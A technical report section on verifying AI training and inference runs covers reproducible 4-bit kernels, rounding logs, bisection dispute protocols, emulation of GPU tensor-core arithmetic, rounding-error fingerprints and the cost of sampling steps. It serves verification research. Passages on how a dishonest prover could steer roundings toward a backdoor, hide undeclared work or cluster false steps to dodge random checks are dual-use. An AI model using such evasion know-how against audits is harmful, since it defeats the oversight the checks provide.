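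MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a power-of-two scale. Before scaling, each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. If all the blocks have the same scale, every product is a multiple of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the largest product, 36, is 144 of these units. A sum of 4,096 products is then at most 4,096 × 144 = 589,824 units. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, so no partial sum needs rounding. Differences between the blocks' scales reduce this margin.

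CertiSum collects a few statistics about each row of numbers when it converts them to 4 bits. It uses these to calculate an upper limit on the sum of the products' absolute values. If the limit is below 2²⁴ units and the numbers are within FP32's normal range, it keeps the chip's fast result. Otherwise, it tries tighter limits and, if they fail, recalculates the sum without rounding. In training on educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix outputs. For attention and nearly all the weight gradients, CertiSum skips the check and uses exact kernels.

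Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-weight model, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200. The losses at every step and the final weights and optimizer states were identical bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own 4-bit kernels, the losses differed from the start, by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code. On the AMD chips, CertiSum's results also stayed identical when the number of GPUs and the division of work changed during the run, because it combines the GPUs' partial sums without rounding them.

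With CertiSum, training steps on AMD chips took 11.8–60.5% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. For the larger inputs, CertiSum was up to 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch's deterministic BF16 mode. These figures are much better than Open-1B's, but the tests used at most four GPUs and the cross-manufacturer runs were short. Speed also depends on the data. In profiled runs, steps on computer code took 16–22% longer than steps on web text. Other formats need their own limits and kernels, and Rhyner and colleagues expect wider ones to require exact recalculation more often.

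### Recording how the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each party add numbers in whatever order its chip uses. Both parties train in FP64, which has 52 mantissa bits to FP32's 23. They round each layer's output to FP32 in the forward pass, and do the same to the gradients passed back through the layers. Different orders of addition usually change only the last few bits of an FP64 result, so rounding to FP32 normally removes the difference.

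Rounding to FP32 fails to make two GPUs' results match when they lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between neighbouring FP32 numbers. One GPU then rounds up and the other rounds down, so a tiny difference becomes a full FP32 step and can spread through the rest of training. The prover therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier uses that record to round the same way where their results would otherwise differ.

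Suppose a layer's output is close to 1.5. Neighbouring FP32 numbers there are g = 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. The prover's A40 and the verifier's Titan XP process the same inputs and get slightly different FP64 results:

1. The A40 gets 1.5 + 0.5001g. This is just above the midpoint, so the prover rounds to 1.5 + g and logs "up".
2. The Titan XP gets 1.5 + 0.4999g, which the verifier would round to 1.5.
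3. The log entry is "up", so the verifier chooses the next FP32 number above its FP64 result, 1.5 + g.

Both parties now have the same FP32 number and pass it to the next layer. If the prover's result had been 1.5 + 0.4g and the verifier's 1.5 + 0.3999g, the prover would have logged "down". The verifier would have rounded down anyway, so the log entry would not have changed its result.

However, the verifier must not follow the logged direction in every case. Suppose the prover's A40 gets 1.5 − 0.0001g and the verifier's Titan XP gets 1.5 + 0.0001g. Both round to 1.5, but the prover rounds up and the verifier rounds down. If the log entry were "up", the verifier would move to 1.5 + g and create an error. The prover therefore logs "ignore" for such values.

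### Choosing the threshold

The prover logs a direction only if rounding moved the value by more than a threshold τ. Let d be the largest difference between the two GPUs' FP64 results for the same inputs. If their results straddle a midpoint, the prover's value is within d of that midpoint, so rounding moves it by at least g/2 − d. If they straddle an FP32 number, rounding moves the prover's value by at most d. The threshold separates these cases if

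d ≤ τ < g/2 − d

This is possible only if d is less than a quarter of the gap g. Srivastava and colleagues use τ = g/4 as their lower limit, then search for higher thresholds by running each type of layer with random inputs on different GPUs. For rounding to FP32, they found thresholds of 0.305g for a convolution, 0.465g for a linear layer and 0.499g for two normalization layers. Convolutions need a lower threshold because they add many products, which makes the GPUs' results differ more.

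If the values were spread evenly between FP32 numbers, the prover would log a direction for about 39% of the convolution's outputs, 7% of the linear layer's and 0.2% of the normalization layers'. The log still has an entry for every value, but long runs of "ignore" compress well.

The method depends on d staying below the limit, and Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this. For instance, if large numbers nearly cancel, the remaining FP64 error could be large compared with the gap around the small result. The thresholds come from tests, so a rare input could exceed them and make an honest prover fail.

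### Exact replication on three GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti, and tested every pair as prover and verifier.

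With ordinary FP32 training, the distance between the two parties' weights grew throughout the run. Training in FP64 and rounding to FP32 without a log did not prevent this. With the log, the two runs matched exactly for every pair of GPUs and both models.

The verifier had to correct very few values. For ResNet-50, it changed about 15 values per step in the forward pass and 10 in the backward pass, out of roughly 456 million log entries. For GPT-2, it changed about 2 in the forward pass and 19 in the backward pass, out of roughly 92 million. Omitting these corrections would let the runs diverge.

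Because the prover can't tell which entries the verifier will need, it has to store them all. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and fit in one byte. The table shows the log size for one training step:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| With zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
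| With stronger rounding and zip compression | 91 MB | 18 MB |

Stronger rounding also sets the last six mantissa bits of each FP32 number to zero. This widens the gap between permitted values, so fewer results straddle a midpoint. With five or six bits removed, the verifier needed no corrections in the steps measured, and the models' test loss hardly changed. But the stronger rounding increased the prover's training time, and without a log, a single result that straddled a midpoint later in a long run would still break the match.

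The claim that logs need over 140 times less storage than saved weights applies to GPT-2. For ResNet-50, the log for one step takes 96 MB, about as much as the model's weights, which take about 92 MB in FP32. A run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs.

The log also grows with the number of tokens in each step, because every token adds layer outputs. GPT-2's steps had only 512 tokens, so its log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would need more than 15 petabytes, even if the model were as small as GPT-2. Open-1B's checkpoints take only about 13 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues suggest predicting which values might straddle a midpoint and logging only those, which would be necessary at this scale.

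### What the time ratios leave out

The prover took 1.2–1.4 times as long per step as the baseline, and the verifier 1.3–1.7 times as long:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without rounding or disk access | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Prover | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Verifier | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |

These ratios measure the overhead of rounding, reading or writing the log, and maintaining the hash tree. They do not compare the method with ordinary training in FP32 or BF16. FP64 numbers take twice as much memory as FP32, and many GPUs process them far more slowly. Srivastava and colleagues list the extra time for higher-precision training as a separate limitation.

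Arun and colleagues compare the 1.2–1.4 times slowdown with RepOps's roughly 1.6 times for Llama-1B and conclude that RepOps has the higher training overhead. Their comparison doesn't show which method is faster, because the models, GPUs and baselines differ. For a developer who would otherwise train in BF16, both figures understate the slowdown.

The experiments also used one GPU at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. The method might still work well when the two parties divide the work differently among GPUs, because it doesn't require them to add in the same order. But both parties would have to apply the same rounding when GPUs combine their results, and gradients summed across thousands of GPUs might differ more than the outputs of a single layer.

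### Can the prover misuse the log?

The log gives a dishonest prover some control over the verifier's calculation. Srivastava and colleagues consider a prover who knows which GPU the verifier will use and can find the values that fall near a midpoint. With n such values, the prover could choose "up" or "down" for each and so select from 2ⁿ different models, or about a million if n is 20.

They reply that the prover could not use this to plant whatever backdoor it wanted, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings and could choose only among models that differ in a few roundings. When they compared pairs of models, changing the GPU moved the weights by an average distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133.2. The models' outputs differed by 0.26 when the GPU changed and by 5.3 when the data order changed. They argue that a client who would accept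 any random data order would probably accept any model the prover could reach through rounding.

This makes a serious attack less likely but does not rule it out. The distances come from ordinary hardware differences, whereas a dishonest prover would choose the roundings that best served its purpose. About 25 corrections per step add up to roughly two million over a 100-pass run of ResNet-50. The prover couldn't try every combination, but it could choose each rounding with a goal in mind. Srivastava and colleagues call for more research on such manipulation.

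As defined, the correction rule has the verifier compare the logged direction with its own but not check whether its value is near a midpoint. A prover could therefore log "up" for a value that clearly rounds down, and the verifier would follow it. Each false entry moves a value by only one FP32 step, but the prover could make millions of them. To prevent this, the verifier should reject any correction to a value further than d from a midpoint. It can also count the corrections, since thousands in one step would be far more than honest GPUs needed in the tests.

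### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Once honest runs match exactly, the prover and verifier can use the Merkle tree of checkpoint hashes to find where two runs first differ. Srivastava and colleagues search the tree with a procedure that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. If the top hashes differ, the prover and verifier compare the two hashes below. If the left ones differ, the first disagreement is in the earlier half of the run; otherwise, it is in the later half. They then repeat the comparison within that half.

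Each comparison halves the search, so 1,024 checkpoints need only ten comparisons. The parties end with two consecutive checkpoints, of which only the first matches. A judge then re-runs only the training between them. A prover who refuses to supply a hash in time fails the check. The procedure also protects the prover, because a verifier who claims that the training was wrong must show where.

Verde uses a similar search but avoids hashing the model after every step. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and Adam optimizer state took about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and 15 seconds for Llama-8B on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. In Verde, each party saves only N checkpoints during training. After a referee finds the first checkpoint where the parties differ, both re-run the interval before it and save N checkpoints within that interval.

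For a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's, and N = 20, the disputed interval shrinks from the whole run to about 4,048 steps, then 203, then 11, and finally one. Each party repeats at most

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of the training, or about 5.3%. With N = 100, the share falls to about 1%, but storage rises. For Llama-8B's weights alone in FP32, it would go from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

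### Narrowing it to one operation

A referee with an ordinary computer may be unable to re-run even one training step of a large model. Verde therefore divides the step into the operations of its forward pass, backward pass and weight update, in a fixed order. For each operation, each party lists what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the two lists differ.

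The parties committed to these lists earlier, because Verde builds each checkpoint's hash from the list for the step that produced it. Neither can therefore submit a new list once the dispute has reached this stage. What the referee does next depends on the difference:

- If the parties disagree about the operation or its connections, the referee compares them with the agreed model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output they both accepted.
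- If they agree on everything except the output, the referee runs that operation and sees which output is correct.

The referee has to do the model's arithmetic only when the disagreement is about an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also divide a large operation into smaller ones. For example, it can check the main matrix product in attention as a series of smaller products that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

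This saves work for the referee, but someone else still has to repeat the training. Verde gives the same job to at least two parties and guarantees the correct result if at least one of them is honest. The total computation therefore at least doubles, before counting the slowdown from RepOps. If all the parties are dishonest, the referee may accept a false result.

A verifier who re-runs only sampled segments could apply the same search within a segment that fails to match. The referee could then determine whether the prover or the verifier produced the wrong output, but a faulty chip and a deliberate change can look the same at that point.

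## Reproducing a chip's exact arithmetic in software

RepOps and rounding logs slow the prover's training, whereas emulation moves the extra work to the verifier. The prover trains with its usual kernels and records which chip and software it used. The verifier then uses software to compute the exact bits that chip would have produced, so the two parties can compare hashes even though the verifier doesn't own the prover's type of chip.

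A chip's arithmetic is hard to reproduce exactly because manufacturers don't publish how their matrix units round. NVIDIA's matrix unit, the tensor core, multiplies two small tiles of numbers and adds the product to a tile of running totals. NVIDIA documents the number formats, but not the order of the additions or the precision inside the unit. In *HAWKEYE*, Badash and colleagues worked these out by giving tensor cores carefully chosen numbers and examining the results.

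### Probing a tensor core

In a 16 × 16 tile, each new entry is the old running total plus 16 products. To measure the internal precision, Badash and colleagues set three of the products to 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ and everything else to zero. The exact answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but before adding, the chip aligns all the numbers with the largest one and drops any bits past the end of its internal format. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the answer was correct up to c = 24 but was 0 at c = 25. So when the largest number is 1, the chip keeps 24 bits after the binary point, one more than FP32 has.

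The table shows what happens to the lost bits in the same arrangement. It gives the third product and the result in units of 2⁻²⁴, the smallest amount that is not lost when added to 1.

| Third product | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Rounding up |
| −0.5 | 0 | Rounding down |
| 1.5 | 1 | Rounding to nearest with ties to even, which gives 2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | Any rounding to nearest, which gives 1 |

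The chip simply cuts the extra bits off.

To find the order of addition, Badash and colleagues picked a group of terms, set them to large values that cancel (around 2²⁰), and set all the other terms to 2⁻²⁰. They then repeated the calculation with the group set to zero. If the chip adds the group by itself first, the large values cancel before they meet the small ones, and both calculations give the same bits. Otherwise, the large values wipe out some of the small ones. Of all the possible groups, only the running total plus the first eight products gave matching bits. Ampere therefore adds those nine numbers first, then adds the other eight products to the result.

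Other tests covered details that an ordinary program would handle differently. The product 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, which standard floating-point arithmetic would rewrite as 1.125 × 2 before adding. The tensor core leaves it as 2.25, so it can keep one more bit of the other terms in the sum. It also does not rescale products of subnormals, the tiniest numbers in a format. For example, 2⁻²⁰ is subnormal in FP16, and the chip treats 2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁴ = 2⁻⁶ as if it were as large as 1, so it discards small terms that it would keep next to an ordinary 2⁻⁶. When it converts the finished sum to FP32, it again cuts off the extra bits.

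### Ampere and Hopper

The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds the running total and all 16 products at once and keeps 25 bits instead of 24. From these rules, one can construct inputs on which the two generations disagree in either direction:

| Nonzero products | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| First 1, second −1, third 2⁻²⁵ | 0 | 2⁻²⁵ |
| First 1, second −1, ninth 2⁻²⁶ | 2⁻²⁶ | 0 |

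In the first case, Hopper's extra bit keeps the small product. In the second, Ampere cancels the large products before adding the ninth product, while Hopper aligns the ninth with 1 and loses it. A verifier can't correct for the difference by using higher precision, because it has to lose the same bits as the prover's chip.

Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a CPU program and compared its output with that of real chips on 100,000 random tile multiplications, and every bit matched. They tested the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations (the L40S is Ada Lovelace), and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats.

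On an Apple M4 Pro processor, the program took 47 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the 16-bit formats and 41 seconds in FP8. At the cuBLAS speed that Gond and colleagues measured on an H100, the same multiplication would take about a quarter of a millisecond, so the program is more than 180,000 times slower. Badash and colleagues did not optimize it, and they argue that an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once. Their argument is reasonable for a referee who has narrowed a dispute to one matrix multiplication, but much less reasonable for a verifier who wants to repeat whole training steps.

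### How far to trust a model of a chip

A software model that is wrong in rare cases would make an honest prover fail, so the quality of the testing matters. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) modelled 11 NVIDIA GPUs by a similar method, but added repeated correction. They built a model from targeted tests, compared it with the chip on millions of random inputs, and used every mismatch to correct the model until none remained.

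The loop revealed that the chips leave products such as 2.25 unscaled, which previous studies, including *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, had missed. On FP16 inputs between −128 and 128, three earlier models gave wrong bits for the V100 (an older chip) in 22.5%, 45% and 55.4% of cases. The two that covered the A100 were wrong in 15.5% of cases.

A user told Khattak and Mikaitis about an error that remained in the corrected models. With extremely small BF16 numbers, Ampere never aligns products to a scale below 2⁻¹³², and Hopper never goes below 2⁻¹³³. Ignoring this limit caused mismatches on the A100 in only 0.006% of tests, even when all the inputs were tiny, and in none of the other random tests. Badash and colleagues report the same two limits, which makes them more credible. But a model can pass a very large random test and still be wrong. With FP8 inputs, a single entry has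 about 10⁷⁷ possible input combinations, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

The finished models matched the chips in every test. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 results, the main differences between generations are:

| Chip | Products added at once | Bits kept after the binary point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Badash and colleagues summed 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001 and got 0.0020 on an A100 but 0 on an L40S, even though the two chips have identical entries. Under the models, a tensor core on either chip that adds all four numbers at once returns 0, because next to 65504 it discards anything below 2⁻⁹ (about 0.00195). The 0.0020 on the A100 therefore probably came from software that arranged the products differently.

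A chip's exact arithmetic can depend on the instruction used as well as the number format. The H100 has an FP8 instruction that keeps only 13 bits after the binary point. Another accepts the same FP8 numbers but converts them to FP16 and uses the more precise 16-bit unit.

In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) use nine algorithms to describe the matrix instructions of ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. They tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs, and the algorithms matched the hardware except in the unused bits of some "not a number" codes, which mark invalid results. AMD's MI250X adds products in small groups with ordinary FP32 additions and replaces subnormals with zero. Its successor, the MI300X, adds products in a wider internal format, and for 16-bit inputs it rounds down when it lines up their sum with the running total,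 which can bias results. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) adds AMD chips to the software of Khattak and Mikaitis. The arithmetic of the matrix units is therefore no longer the main obstacle to emulation, at least for the chips these researchers tested.

### From one tile to a whole model

A language model's forward pass combines thousands of tiles and includes many operations that don't use tensor cores. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya describes a CPU emulator that covers the entire forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model. The emulator combines the tensor-core models of Khattak and Mikaitis and of Xie and colleagues with several other parts.

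A large matrix multiplication passes the running total from one tile to the next. The size of that total affects which bits of the next products the GPU cuts off, so the emulator has to process the tiles in the same order as the kernel. The emulator also has to round to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a BF16 result to memory.

Cankaya ran the GPUs' instructions for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots on every possible input and saved the answers, so the verifier can look them up without the GPU. The table for the exponential alone takes 4 gigabytes. For the sines and cosines that encode a token's position, the emulator has to copy NVIDIA's math library, because CPU libraries give slightly different values.

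**Compiler changes.** The emulator has to copy the compiler's use of reciprocals and fused multiply-adds, which the kernel's source code does not show.

**Attention.** FlashAttention-2 processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of weights, ℓ. When a new block has scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the program updates m and then computes

ℓ ← 2^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ + 2^(s₁ − m_new) + 2^(s₂ − m_new) + …

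The first factor rescales the old sum to the new maximum. The GPU compiler merges this multiplication with the first addition, so the emulator must round once there instead of twice. The program also adds each block's values directly to a running output, which again affects the bits that the tensor core cuts off.

PyTorch normally uses the cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS picks its kernels. Cankaya therefore queried the library for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and stored the results in a catalogue. Entries for hundreds of thousands of shapes take up only megabytes. Each kernel in the catalogue adds in one of four patterns, and the emulator implements all four.

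### Exact matches on Qwen3-4B

Each layer of the model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately with three large matrix multiplications. Cankaya first compared the emulator with GPUs that used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix kernels. In the feed-forward block, every number matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention block, Cankaya reports that all 71 million intermediate numbers matched on the A100 for a 4,000-token text.

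Without the catalogue, this emulator could not always reproduce ordinary PyTorch. On the L40 with 256 tokens, 71% of the numbers from the last multiplication in the feed-forward block were different, typically by one or two units in the last place. With the catalogue, the results against cuBLAS were:

| Chip | 100 tokens | 250 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
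| L40S | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| H100 | 37.9% of numbers differ in one multiplication | Exact | Exact | Exact |

The H100 mismatch came from a family of closed NVIDIA kernels called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes used for texts shorter than 250 tokens. Cankaya had not worked out these kernels' order of addition. On the A100, a complete forward pass through all 36 layers also matched exactly.

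This is strong evidence that a verifier can reproduce inference without the prover's chip, but it comes from one fairly small model. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the emulator didn't support, but did not emulate the model.

### Recovering the order inside cuBLAS

Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS's closed-source kernels add numbers, using a method much like the test for tensor cores. They then wrote their own kernels that add in the same order.

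Yang and colleagues tested how cuBLAS divides a 576-term sum into parts. They set the first term to 2⁻¹⁵, two neighbouring terms to 1,024 and −1,024, and the rest to zero. If the pair is in the same part as the small term, adding 1,024 rounds the small term away and the result is 0. They moved the pair along the sum, and the small term first survived when the pair reached position 192. At position 383, the result returned to 0 because the pair straddled the next boundary and no longer cancelled within one part. cuBLAS had therefore divided the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

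They repeated such tests for each kind of kernel and built a table for each combination of chip and library version. On NVIDIA's GB300, they compared their FP16 kernels with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes, and 110,753 matched in every bit. The other 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves out the last few terms of a very long sum. Adding 8,648 ones, for example, gave 8,640. Apart from this bug, their kernels also matched cuBLAS on the GB200 and H100, including in nvjet cases, so the same method might close the gap in Cankaya's emulator. A verifier would have to copy the bug, because a verifier whose emulator added all 8,648 terms would reject an honest prover.

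These kernels still run on NVIDIA GPUs. Yang and colleagues assume that a tensor core adds its products exactly and rounds once, but the chip models show that it cuts off bits before adding. This simplification causes no mismatch when both programs use the same tensor cores, because both lose the same bits. A verifier working on a CPU would need both the order of operations from Yang and colleagues and the internal rounding from the chip models.

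They also wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels will always produce the same bits. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels, it never labeled two versions equivalent when their outputs differed. But it was often too cautious, sorting 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups when their outputs fell into only 266. A verifier could use such a checker to approve a faster substitute for the prover's kernel, but the guarantee covers only NVIDIA's assembly language, and the final translation into machine code could still change the order of operations.

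### What training would still need

None of these projects has emulated a training step. Badash and colleagues tested only matrix multiplications, Cankaya tested the forward pass, and Yang and colleagues did not measure any effect on training.

The backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications on the same tensor cores, so the chip models should apply to it too, but the matrix shapes differ. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over the tokens in a batch, which for Open-1B means 16,384 terms. The catalogue would need entries for these shapes, and someone would have to work out the order of addition in attention's backward kernels and in the gradients of the normalization layers.

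Atomic adds are a more basic obstacle, because an emulator can't predict their order from the chip, the software and the inputs. A prover who wants its training to be emulable must therefore switch to fixed-order kernels, which slow the backward pass in attention. Emulation can still spare the prover the larger slowdown of RepOps.

The emulator must also reproduce how chips exchange gradients, including the number format they send them in. In a run like Open-1B's, every weight's gradient combines contributions from 48 GPUs, so the verifier has to emulate all 48 to reproduce a single update, unless the prover has recorded each GPU's contribution.

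The optimizer looks easier to reproduce because it needs few long sums. But AdamW uses square roots and divisions, and a compiler may merge its multiplications and additions. Cankaya's methods for special functions and merged operations should also work for these, although nobody has reported testing them on an optimizer.

All these parts have to be right for the checkpoint hashes to match. An incomplete emulator could still be useful if the verifier accepts results within a tolerance. While building the emulator, Cankaya found that correcting each mismatch reduced the remaining error. A verifier who emulated most of the prover's rounding could therefore set a tighter tolerance, leaving less room for forgery.

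### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

If a verifier can predict every rounding error, the errors become evidence of how the prover did the computation. Cankaya argues that they form a fingerprint of the hardware and software. Suppose a prover says it processed one request at a time on an A100 but actually processed five. If cuBLAS used different kernels for the two batch sizes, the output bits would not match the verifier's prediction for a single request. The mismatch could expose work the prover wanted to hide, such as unreported requests in a batch.

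The fingerprint is this sharp only if the verifier can reproduce the claimed setup exactly. Cankaya measured how well it still detects false claims when the verifier re-runs the work on another type of chip without emulation. Each value in the table is the difference caused by a false claim and the change of chip together, divided by the difference caused by the change of chip alone. A value near 1 means the false claim adds too little difference to detect.

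| What the prover misreports | Reading a prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention program | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Kernel that converts compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not reported |

A verifier with the wrong chip and no emulator could therefore catch only the first two. The tests covered only inference. They replayed work from an A100 on an H100 and, for the attention program, also replayed work from an H100 on an A100.

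Even bit-exact results don't always identify a single setup. In Cankaya's tests, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical results. The A40 differed from the A100 although both are Ampere chips, probably because the software chose different kernels for it. A mismatch proves that something in the claim is wrong or that a chip malfunctioned, but to learn what happened, the verifier has to try other setups until one reproduces the results.

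A match also does not establish which software ran, because different programs can add in the same order. The kernels that Yang and colleagues wrote, for example, reproduce cuBLAS's output bit for bit. When they merged a matrix multiplication with the operation after it, the combined kernel ran at 95–168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel. A prover could claim to use the standard software, run a faster program with identical output and use the time saved for undeclared work. Cankaya's claim covers only changes that affect the numbers, so it does not cover this substitution.

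A result's exact bits are evidence of which chip produced them only if imitating that chip is impractical. A prover could in principle use one chip and emulate another's bits, but an emulator about as slow as the current CPU programs would take far too long on a large workload. Faster emulators would help verifiers but would also make this kind of forgery easier.

Kernels designed for reproducibility remove parts of the fingerprint. With batch-invariant kernels, a verifier can't tell from the output how many requests the prover processed together, and with RepOps, it can't tell the type of chip either. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check. If the verifier needed to confirm the batch size, for example, the agreement would have to forbid the batch-invariant kernels that make re-running easier.

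## What re-running part of a large training run costs and shows

Checking a sample of training steps costs money in two places. The prover may have to train with slower kernels so that honest re-runs match, and the verifier has to pay for the steps it repeats. As a share of the original run, the extra computation is

overhead = d + s × k/N

N is the number of steps in the run, and k is the number the verifier re-runs. The prover's slowdown is d, so d = 0.1 means training takes 10% longer. The verifier's compute per step, as a multiple of the original run's, is s. It is about 1 on the prover's type of chip, and could be 1,000 or more if the verifier has to emulate that chip in software.

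### How many steps to check

Suppose the prover has falsified a share p of the steps, and the verifier re-runs k steps picked at random after the prover has committed to the record. All the picks miss the false steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This assumes that a false step always fails the check, which is reasonable when the parties compare hashes but not when the verifier allows a tolerance.

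In a run of 300,000 steps, misreporting 0.1% means 300 false steps. The table shows the chance of catching the prover and the price of the re-runs, leaving out d:

| Steps re-run | Chance of catching 0.1% false steps | Cost if s = 1 | Cost if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 0.1% of the run | 1 run |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 3.3 runs |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1% | 10 runs |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.3% | 33 runs |

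Cankaya uses the same formula in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and concludes that an audit needs hundreds to thousands of checks to be statistically useful.

The detection formula does not depend on the length of the run. For a run of 3 million steps, 3,000 checks would still catch 0.1% misreporting with 95% probability, and would mean re-running only 0.1% of the steps. This helps only if a cheat has to falsify more steps in a longer run. Liu and Sharma cite research by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes nearly the same number of bad examples whatever the model's size. If 30 false steps are enough for a backdoor, 3,000 checks would catch at least one of them 26% of the time in the shorter run and 3% of the time in the longer one. The number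 of checks would then have to grow with the run, and the saving from sampling would disappear.

### The prover's slowdown usually costs more

With d = 10%, s = 1 and 3,000 checks, the overhead is 11%, of which ten percentage points come from the prover's slower kernels. (If the verifier uses the same slow kernels, s = 1.1 and the overhead is 11.1%.) Doubling the number of checks adds one point and raises the chance of detection to 99.8%. Halving the slowdown cuts the overhead by five points. A government that wanted cheaper verification would therefore do better to pay for faster deterministic kernels than to check less. For a run like Open-1B, which was about five times slower than ordinary training, the checks would account for very little of the overhead.

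Cankaya's draft proposes that verification equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A 10% slowdown costs about as much as buying 10% more chips, so it would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for checking the training steps.

Liu and Sharma's measurements on training are consistent with this. Repeating 1% of the updates should add roughly 1% to the computing time, so most of their 19% overhead presumably comes from the fingerprinting and copying at every step.

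If emulation takes 1,000 times as much compute as the original computation (s = 1,000), the verifier's 3,000 steps take as much compute as ten complete runs, which is more than a 10% slowdown would add. At this sampling rate, emulation would take less compute than the slowdown only if s were below 10.

### Why long segments raise the price

The calculation assumes that the verifier can check each step separately. With a checkpoint only every 100 steps, the verifier has to re-run whole segments, and the number it must check depends on where the prover put the false steps. If the 300 false steps are scattered over 300 of the 3,000 segments, one segment in ten is false, and 29 checks give a 95% chance of picking a false one. That means re-running about 2,900 steps, much as before. But a prover who expects random checks would put all 300 false steps in three segments. The verifier would then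 have to check 63% of the segments to have the same chance of picking at least one of the three.

Saving a checkpoint at every step removes this problem but takes a lot of storage. Open-1B's checkpoints are 16 gigabytes each, so 300,000 of them would take 4.8 petabytes. A model with a trillion weights and the same numerical formats would need about 3 exabytes.

The prover could instead keep a hash of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and regenerate the chosen states on request. For 3,000 random steps, the prover would have to repeat about 37% of the run, even if it went through each segment only once. This would be in addition to the verifier's computation, which would stay at 1% of the run.

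Drawing the sample during training requires less storage. After the prover commits to a step, a random draw from an outside source selects that step with a probability of 1%. If it is selected, the prover keeps the weights and optimizer state from before and after it. A run the size of Open-1B would keep about 6,000 checkpoints, or 96 terabytes. Liu and Sharma's system also chooses and repeats steps while training continues.

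Su and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about segment length. They estimated the total computing time for fine-tuning part of a 4-billion-weight language model over a million steps, with a committee of five verifiers. The figures are multiples of the time for the same training without verification:

| Share of steps re-run | 1-step segments | 100-step segments | 2,000-step segments |
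|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 16.5 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 15% | 37.1 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

Long segments need less work here because Su and colleagues hold the share of steps fixed. The committee must load checkpoints and check their hashes for each segment it opens, and this is far more work than the training when the segment is a single step, so s in the formula is much larger for short segments. But re-running 5% of the steps in 2,000-step segments means checking only 25 of the 500 segments. If five of the segments were false, the committee would find at least one of them about 23% of the time.

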